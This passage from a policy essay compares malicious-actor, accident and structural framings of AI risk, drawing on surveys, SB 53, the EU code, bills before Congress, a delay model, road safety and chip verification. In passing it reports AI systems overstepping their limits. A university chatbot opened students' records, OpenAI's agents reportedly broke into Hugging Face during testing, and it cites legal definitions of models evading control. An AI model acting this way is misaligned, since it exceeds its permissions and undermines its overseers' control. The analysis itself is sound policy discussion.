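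Two of their other arguments apply more directly. One is that companies opposed to taxes and regulation have spent billions of dollars promoting individual remedies. AI companies could similarly prefer to talk about foreign rivals or criminals among their customers, as some of Silicon Valley's critics say they do. The other is that officials have limited time. A minister who works all year on a bill against AI-assisted terrorism may have no time for a competition bill, even if she considers both important.

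### A direct test with AI headlines

The best experiments on AI itself found little sign of distraction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings that AI may wipe out humanity make people care less about harms already happening, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. That complaint resembles the one about the actor framing.

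Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

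The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But people remained more convinced that AI could and would cause immediate harms than a catastrophe. In the first experiment, the headlines even slightly raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which was larger, people who had read those headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

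This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop people from thinking about other harms. It is only indirect evidence about the actor framing, because many immediate harms, such as fake pornography, involve a bad actor, while an existential risk could arise without one, for example from a race between careful companies.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open how such stories affect institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, and the attention of regulators. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The result and their argument could both be true. A person can worry about one thing without worrying less about another, but an agency that hires ten more specialists in biological weapons has less money for economists.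 A closer test would be to show people headlines about criminals using AI and then ask them to divide a fixed safety budget.

### What experts worry about

People who study AI risk professionally have not forgotten structural causes. The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave their joint highest severity rating to competitive dynamics, meaning companies or states racing to build and use AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. They came from 37 countries and answered in up to three rounds between September and November 2025, seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons before each new round.

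| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 (95% interval) | With practical measures | Share naming it a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% | Not in the top five |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 23.5% |

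The experts thought weapons and cyberattacks somewhat more likely than competition to lead to catastrophe, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. They also expected practical measures to reduce the danger from competition more than the danger from concentrated power. They may consider competition easier to manage, but Saeri and colleagues caution that the estimate for competition could have fallen more only because it started higher.

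The last column offers some support for the critics. Competition tied for first in severity, yet it was not among the five risks experts named most often when they could pick three. Weapons and cyberattacks came first in those picks. However, power centralisation came second, and it doesn't require anybody to break a rule. The two measures also come from different people, because experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, while everyone could choose their top three from all 24. Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics.

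Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may rank high because they come to mind easily. That would fit the psychological research, but a simpler explanation is that many experts may regard competition as a cause of the other harms and, with only three votes, choose the harms.

The severity scale could also have favoured sudden harms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a million deaths from a weapon is easier to picture than a gradual change in society. They surveyed specialists in AI risk, who are the least likely people to overlook an unusual threat, so a poll of ministers or police chiefs might produce quite different results.

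### What the news covers

News reports reach more people than expert surveys do. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect the articles mentioned and then to sort the resulting 47,731 summaries into categories.

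Only 466 of the summaries, about 1%, were about structure and power. This category covers the concentration of AI among a few companies or governments and its effects on competition, innovation and safety. Another 31% were about "societal" risks. At first sight, journalists seem to ignore structural risk almost completely.

The 1% figure is too low, because GPT-4o was bad at recognising this category. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand and put 22 of them (2.1%) under structure and power. GPT-4o found only 27% of those 22. It also put some other summaries there by mistake, which partly offset the ones it missed. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3%, which is still small.

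A more serious problem is that the category leaves out most of what "structural" means in this debate. Job losses and financial instability fall under societal risks, which also include fraud, fake news and election manipulation. In the hand-sorted sample, economic risks made up almost half of the societal group and were the largest single category overall, at 13%, followed by deception and manipulation at 9%. About a quarter of the articles that reported negative effects mentioned economic risks. So journalists often write about harms that no bad actor causes, but much less often about who controls AI or how companies compete.

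We can't tell from the count whether the articles explain what causes these harms. An article about job losses would count as covering economic risks whether it described the incentives that lead every company in a market to automate or described one greedy employer. A mention in the last paragraph is also weaker evidence of attention than a front-page headline. The sample excludes paywalled articles, articles in other languages and all of Latin America, and it ends two years before the companies' public calls for a slowdown.

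### What official bodies look for

The critics have better examples in government. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he wanted to protect people from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". That June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its stated priorities included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

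Kyle's explanation relies almost entirely on the actor framing. But he also said that the institute's work would not change, and its research agenda later that year still included autonomous AI systems, AI's influence on people and the resilience of society. The new name is therefore weak evidence that British officials changed what they study. A fall in the share of staff and money that goes to problems other than misuse would be stronger evidence. The institute was also never responsible for every problem. The Competition and Markets Authority, for example, deals with monopolies.

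### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

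- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Only the first normally involves a malicious person, so SB 53 covers more than human bad actors. The second still describes the model as a kind of criminal, much as the DeepMind paper counted AI systems among possible adversaries.

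The single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. An AI agent's theft of $1.2 billion in one attack would count, but a thousand unrelated thefts by agents of $2 million each, totaling $2 billion, would not. Removing the condition would cover those thefts but few structural harms, because the list of what the model must do would still exclude the rest. For example, pricing software that overcharged drivers by $2 billion would still be excluded, since charging a high price is not theft. SB 53 also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, which excludes the armed forces' hurried adoption of AI.

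The definition does cover some harms that have structural causes. If competition leads a developer to release a model too early and the model then helps somebody make a virus, the developer still had to assess that risk, regardless of why it hurried.

The narrow definition also has an innocent explanation. An incident has a date, a place and victims, so a company can report it and a court can decide whether it happened. People could become too dependent on AI gradually, with no specific day that anyone could report.

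### What counts as a systemic risk in Europe

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) covers a wider range of risks. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful, large-scale manipulation of people.

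They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code's examples include concentration of power and threats to democratic processes, economic security and the environment. These harms do not have to come from a single incident, so one that builds up over years can count.

It is less certain that companies will identify such harms. The code names the four main risks in advance, but each company is the first to judge whether its own model poses any others. A company has little reason to conclude that its own market power threatens society. It also assesses one model at a time, while the harm may come from many companies' models together. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an arms race in such systems falls outside it.

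### Which harms other laws cover

A gap in a law on frontier AI matters less if another law fills it. The table gives a rough guide.

| Structural harm | SB 53 | EU code | Other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing programs keep prices high without an agreement | Outside | Probably outside | Competition law, which usually requires an agreement |
| A few companies come to control AI | Outside | An example that companies may have to consider | Merger control and rules against abuse of a dominant position |
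| AI replaces many workers | Outside | Possibly, as a risk to society | Notice periods and unemployment insurance |
| People become dependent on chatbots | Outside | Possibly, as manipulation or a risk to health | Consumer law and rules on companion chatbots |
| Rivalry leads developers to cut testing | Only the incidents that may follow | Only the risks of each model | No EU or US law limits the pace |
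| AI makes nuclear deterrence less stable | Outside | Outside | Treaties, if states agree to them |

In California, attention to catastrophic incidents does not seem to have driven out attention to other problems. Within weeks of signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom also signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks, and AB 325, which restricts pricing algorithms that competitors share. He vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The legislature had considered all of these problems in the same year, so a lack of attention does not explain the veto.

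The pricing law shows that lawmakers can notice a structural harm and still pass a law that doesn't cover it. AB 325 forbids companies from using a shared algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others into following its prices. The programs in Calvano's experiments did neither, because each learned by itself that undercutting was unprofitable. Lawyers have long looked for an agreement when prices are suspiciously high, which is a form of the actor framing much older than AI. Germany has gone further by allowing its competition authority, since 2023, to impose remedies on a market where competition is seriously and persistently failing, even if no company has broken the law. In principle, the authority could use this power on petrol stations whose software keeps prices high.

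Employment laws can replace some of a worker's lost income, but not the leverage over governments and employers that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

### The bills before Congress

Some American lawmakers now want to close the largest gap in the table, the race between developers. In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stricter state laws.

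Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That requirement could weaken one incentive to rush, since a company that skipped its tests might not get permission to release the model.

The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, treats the race as a danger in its own right. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and place government evaluators inside the companies. Its drafters did consider structural causes. But the draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

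## Which policies each framing supports

People who disagree about the main danger can support the same policy for different reasons. For example, the SAFE AI Act is aimed partly at the AI race, but its evaluators could also catch a model that helps terrorists. The table is a rough guide to what three threat models imply about nine policies.

| Policy | If the worry is malicious actors | If the worry is accidents | If the worry is structural causes |
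|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Yes, against theft | Yes, since a model might copy itself out | Mixed: protects a lead that could buy time, but also a monopoly |
| Testing before release | Yes, for dangerous abilities | Yes, if the tests themselves are safe | Yes, if every developer must do it |
| Limits on open-weight models | Yes, because nobody can recall them | Yes, for the same reason | Mixed: may slow a race, but concentrates power |
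| Export controls | Yes, against hostile states | Little to say | Mixed: may frighten a rival into racing harder |
| Liability | Weak, because attackers rarely pay | Yes | Yes, for harm that a court can trace |
| Incident reporting | Yes, with attack methods kept secret | Yes | Yes, though gradual harms are hard to report |
| Competition law | Little to say | Little to say | Mixed: limits companies' power, but may add competitors to a race |
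| Agreements to slow down | No, if hostile states would cheat | Yes, for time to learn | Yes |
| Support for displaced workers | Little to say | Little to say | Yes |

The last column has the most mixed answers because structural risks include both competition and concentrated power, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Breaking up a dominant AI company would reduce its power but could add a competitor to the race. Competition law could also hinder a joint slowdown because it generally forbids competitors to restrict output together, so companies might need a government's permission.

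Liability works best for moderate harms. A company worth $500 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay at most 5% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

### An agreement and a conflict

All three threat models support incident reporting. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, Anna August (2026) describes auditing a university's AI system that was supposed to answer only general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but had started opening students' personal records. Engineers fixed the problem, but nobody made an official record of it because no rule required one.

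A hacker might have used the same flaw to reach the records, so people who fear attackers would want other universities to hear about it. An accident researcher would call it a near miss and want to study it before somebody got hurt. The structural argument supports making reporting compulsory. A company that voluntarily reports its failures looks worse than a competitor that stays silent, so each has a reason to say nothing unless all of them must report. According to August, the European Union's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems does not start until December 2027, and it would not cover a near miss.

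Export controls divide people more sharply. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei credited American chip controls with much of the country's lead over China. He wanted Congress to tighten them and called two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. This policy is an obvious choice for someone who mainly fears what an autocratic government would do with powerful AI. Someone who mainly fears a race will worry that China's leaders will see the controls as an attempt to keep their country permanently weak and take more risks to catch up.

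Both could be right, since controls can both lengthen a lead and increase hostility. To choose between them, a government needs to know how much longer the lead becomes and how its rival responds, and it can't learn either by calling the rival a bad actor.

### Whether a careful developer should delay

Suppose a careful developer thinks releasing its next model now would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. Six more months of testing would reduce this to 6%. In the meantime, a less careful developer might take the lead with a model that carries a 30% chance.

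Let *R* be the risk without a delay, *a* the reduction from testing, *B* the risk if the worse developer leads, and *b* the probability that a delay lets it take the lead. The total risk with a delay is (1 − *b*)(*R* − *a*) + *bB*. This is lower than *R* when

*a*(1 − *b*) > *b*(*B* − *R*).

The left side is the expected gain from testing, which the world gets only if the careful developer stays in front. The right side is the expected loss from losing the lead to someone worse. With the figures above, a delay lowers the total risk only if *b*, the chance of being overtaken, is below one-sixth. Delaying lowers the total risk from 10% to 8.4% if that chance is 10%, but raises it to 13.2% if the chance is 30%.

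The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumptions | Delay helps if *b* is below |
|---|---|
| *R* = 10%, *a* = 4 points, *B* = 30% | 17% |
| Testing achieves less (*a* = 1 point) | 5% |
| The other developer is more dangerous (*B* = 60%) | 7% |
| The other developer is less dangerous (*B* = 15%) | 44% |
| Even the careful developer is dangerous (*R* = 28%) | 67% |

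People who think AI is fairly safe in good hands will put *R* low and *B* high, and conclude that the good developer should seldom wait. Those who think nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely will put *R* close to *B*, and conclude that losing the lead does little harm and a delay is usually worthwhile. The two groups could agree on every policy for testing and security and still give this developer opposite advice about whether to wait.

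The developer is also a poor judge of whether it is safer than its rivals. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit in September, wrote of his former colleagues at Anthropic that "they believe no one else will act responsibly", as quoted by TheWrap. Suppose three companies each put their own risk at 10% and everyone else's at 30%, and each sees a 50% chance of being overtaken if it delays. Then none of them will delay. If all three are in fact equally careful, *B* equals *R*, and any of them could have delayed without adding to the danger.

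The calculation leaves out the benefits people lose while they wait for a useful model, and it treats every catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who expects a dictatorship to misuse AI might reasonably count that misuse as part of *B*.

#### How an agreement changes the odds

A company deciding alone has to take *b* more or less as it finds it. Governments, or the companies acting together, can change it.

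If the careful developer has a 50% chance of being overtaken, delaying alone would raise the total risk from 10% to 18%. Suppose instead that both developers sign an agreement to delay. There is a 40% chance that the less careful one tries to cheat, and inspectors catch and stop three-quarters of such attempts in time. The chance of being overtaken then falls to 10%, and the total risk with a delay to 8.4%. The agreement makes waiting for the tests safer than not waiting, even though neither developer has become more responsible and the less careful one's model would still carry a 30% risk.

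An agreement's effect depends on enforcement as much as on signatures. If inspectors stopped only a quarter of the attempts, the chance of being overtaken would be 30% and the total risk would be 13.2%, which is lower than the risk from delaying alone but higher than the risk from not delaying.

Measures against malicious actors can also change *b*, the chance of being overtaken. Good security stops a careless group from overtaking the leader by stealing its model. Export controls can slow a foreign rival, but they may also make it hastier, which would raise *B*, the rival's risk. If they cut *b* from 50% to 30% but raised *B* from 30% to 45%, the total risk under a unilateral delay would fall only from 18% to 17.7%.

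### Road safety as a test

American road safety offers some evidence of what happens when officials pay less attention to blame and more to people's surroundings. For decades, much of the advice was about careless people. Streetsblog SF's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact* (2015) reproduces a graph from a 1933 insurance company publication that attributed road deaths to individuals' decisions and left out the rapid growth in driving.

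However, officials never blamed only individuals. According to the University of North Carolina's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, which draws on the historian Peter Norton, the approach from the 1920s to the 1960s combined education and enforcement with engineering, and officials blamed badly designed roads as well as reckless drivers and "jaywalkers".

In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader turned attention to the cars, accusing manufacturers of selling dangerous designs. In 1966 Congress passed two laws that let the federal government set standards for vehicles and roads. William Haddon, a physician, was the first head of the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, he examined what the person, the vehicle and the road each contributed before, during and after a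 crash. If a drunk driver hit a lamp post, for example, police might have stopped him earlier, a seat belt might have held him in place, and a post that breaks away on impact might have saved his life. Haddon still considered the driver, but his method gave officials more places to intervene.

The death rates below come from *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–1995* (1997) and, for 2025, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*.

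| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1925 | 16.98 |
| 1961 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 5.50 |
| 1976 | 3.25 |
| 1995 | 1.72 |
| 2025 | 1.10 |

The rate had risen since 1961, but it fell by 41% in the decade after the 1966 laws, and by 2025 it was 80% below its 1966 level. The new approach did not start the improvement, because the rate had also fallen over the earlier period, by an average of 2.7% a year both from 1925 to 1966 and from 1966 to 2025. The rise in the early 1960s suggests that the improvement was running out, and the new approach may have kept it going.

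Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, separated the effect of safer vehicles from other causes of the fall in road deaths. Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Vehicle technology, including the wider use of seat belts, cut the risk by 56%, and all other changes cut it by 57%. (The first left 44% of the risk and the second left 43% of that, or about 19% of the original.) Kahane estimated that the technology had saved 613,501 lives. He wrote the evaluation for his own agency, about the field it works in, and his total includes improvements that manufacturers made voluntarily, but it is still strong evidence that redesigning vehicles saved a great many people.

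It does not explain the rapid fall just after 1966. Safer vehicles had reduced the risk by less than 10% by 1975, when many older cars were still on the road. Kahane points to a large generation of young drivers growing older, new interstate highways, more women driving, the energy crisis and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies* (2016) adds that all four abrupt falls in the death rate since 1970 coincided with recessions.

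Rules for individual drivers also mattered. The only sudden improvement in Kahane's measure of vehicle safety came between 1984 and 1988, when states began requiring people to wear the seat belts that their cars already had. Nationwide, belt use rose from about 11% in 1981 to 68% in 1997, according to the CDC. Seat belts work only when people wear them, so the police who enforced these laws deserve part of the credit for the lives that belts saved. Deaths in crashes involving alcohol also fell by 39% from 1982, as states passed tougher laws and enforced them more strictly.

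Other countries improved road safety more than the United States did. Evans, in *Traffic Fatality Reductions* (2014), found that in the 1970s the United States had the lowest death rate for the distance travelled among countries with comparable data, but that by 2011 it ranked 13th of 19. Annual road deaths fell by 41% in the United States between 1972 and 2011, and by 81% in the Netherlands. Geography explains some of the difference in death rates. NHTSA notes in its own comparison of countries that in 2013 the rate on America's rural local roads was 6.6 times the rate on its urban interstates. But geography is a poor explanation for such a large change in rank. Evans, who had worked for General Motors, has long argued that American policy paid too much attention to vehicles and too little to how people drive. Whether or not he is right about the cause, the 1966 reforms were not enough to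 keep the country ahead.

The parallel with AI supports rules on design, with two caveats. First, new standards don't change the cars already on the road, just as new release rules wouldn't change the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Second, Congress could bind every company that sold cars in the United States, including foreign ones, but it cannot set rules for a laboratory in China that doesn't need American customers.

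### What each framing can cost

A government preoccupied with malicious actors has good reasons for secrecy, since attackers may learn what to try from published test results. But secrecy also keeps developers from learning from near misses. Such a government may also decide to do dangerous work itself. The historian Philip Zelikow told a conference at the Hoover Institution that governments preparing for the misuse of AI will have to sponsor research into its dangers, and he wanted standards for that research. The work would also increase the number of insiders who could misuse it, as biodefence work did after the anthrax letters.

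Surveillance is also tempting, because an agency looking for a few attackers can always argue for collecting data on everyone. Bostrom's vulnerable world is the extreme case, in which missing one person could be fatal. Amodei warns that American agencies can already buy bulk data about citizens from private companies, and that AI could infer the most private details of their lives from it.

Fear of theft also favours concentrating power. If each company that holds a dangerous model has a 2% chance a year of having it stolen, the annual chance of at least one theft is about 18% with ten companies and 4% with two. A government that thinks only about theft will prefer two companies, but may later find them very hard to control.

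Focusing on structure also has drawbacks, because when everyone shares a problem, each person can wait for somebody else to solve it. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a chief executive who keeps building AI he considers dangerous in the hope that humanity will rally in time. Most politicians seem to assume that the engineers will deal with the problem. Iris Marion Young proposed giving more responsibility to those with more power, but somebody still has to name them and tell them what to do.

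People who look for structural remedies can also ask for agreements that nobody can enforce. The R Street Institute (2023) called bans and pauses on AI futile because many nations would never give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing. Sceptics can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran one of the largest biological weapons programmes ever. Zelikow said that American intelligence took nearly twenty years to prove it. The convention had no inspections, though, so its failure is better evidence against unverified promises than against agreements in general.

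Domestic agreements can be just as weak. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House accord lets AI companies define their own oversight. An official who wanted an industry-wide rule could mistake the accord for one.

Structural remedies are also slow. A hospital that criminals may attack next week needs its software fixed now, and neither a treaty nor a new theory of incentives will fix it. If the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is right about a coming wave of attacks, a government that puts its best people on a long negotiation could leave its hospitals exposed.

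### Combining the two

Amodei's June paper is a serious attempt to cover both kinds of danger. It proposes that qualified outsiders test whether each model above a computing-power threshold could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research in ways that speed up the other dangers. The government could block the release of a model that failed to meet the standard, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Companies would have to protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

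The biological weapons test targets malicious users, and the loss-of-control test targets the model itself. Requiring both tests is the structural part of the proposal, because no company would then lose customers to a competitor that skipped them. The new power would cover only those four risks and come with protections against political favouritism.

Its main weakness is that it controls the release of models but not their development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any release that a regulator could have blocked. A company could also keep a model unreleased and use it to speed up its own research, so the race could continue without public releases. August's proposals would fill part of this gap by requiring developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and admit independent auditors to the places where they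 test models. These measures don't require anyone to slow down, which makes them easier to adopt but leaves developers under pressure to hurry.

For workers, Amodei suggests measures such as wage insurance. Someone who lost a job paying $60,000 and took one paying $45,000 could receive the $15,000 difference. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would consider a universal basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. These payments would replace lost income but, like existing employment laws, would not restore workers' bargaining power.

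Other parts of the paper do address power. Amodei wants courts or a review panel to be able to stop autonomous weapons, and he wants a ban on using fully autonomous ones domestically. He also wants people facing government action to have a right to AI advice as capable as the AI the government uses against them. He says neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. For companies, he proposes regulation and stronger internal checks, such as Anthropic's independent trust. The internal checks are less convincing, since Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause under competitive pressure.

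Internationally, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, while denying advanced chips to other countries. Those countries could join if they met its standards, ideally until the whole world belonged. The coalition could work like the agreement in the delay calculation, because members would have less reason to fear being overtaken by one another. It would do much less to ease competition with a country that stayed out. China's leaders might see an offer to join on these terms as an ultimatum, and the paper includes no plan for verifying limits with a rival that refuses.

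#### Checking an international limit

Verification is easier for AI than for biological weapons in one respect. A weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed having these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check the snapshots against them. Governments would also track chips from the factory to stop anyone building up a secret stock.

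Inspectors could detect a violation by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and is using 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 500 chips chosen at random, they have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The method fails if the forbidden run uses chips that the country never declared, so tracking chips matters more than the size of the sample. Cheating also gets easier as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

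A limit on the pace of AI research would be harder to check than a limit on the size of training runs. Thousands of agents writing software for customers look much like thousands writing software for the next model, and an inspector would have to read confidential work to tell them apart. Companies and governments would be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors do that.

A register of advanced chips would help enforce both export controls and a slowdown, so people with very different threat models could support building one now. Using it for both purposes at once would be harder, because a government that cannot buy the chips has little reason to let foreign inspectors count the ones it has, unless the inspections are part of a deal that lets it buy more.
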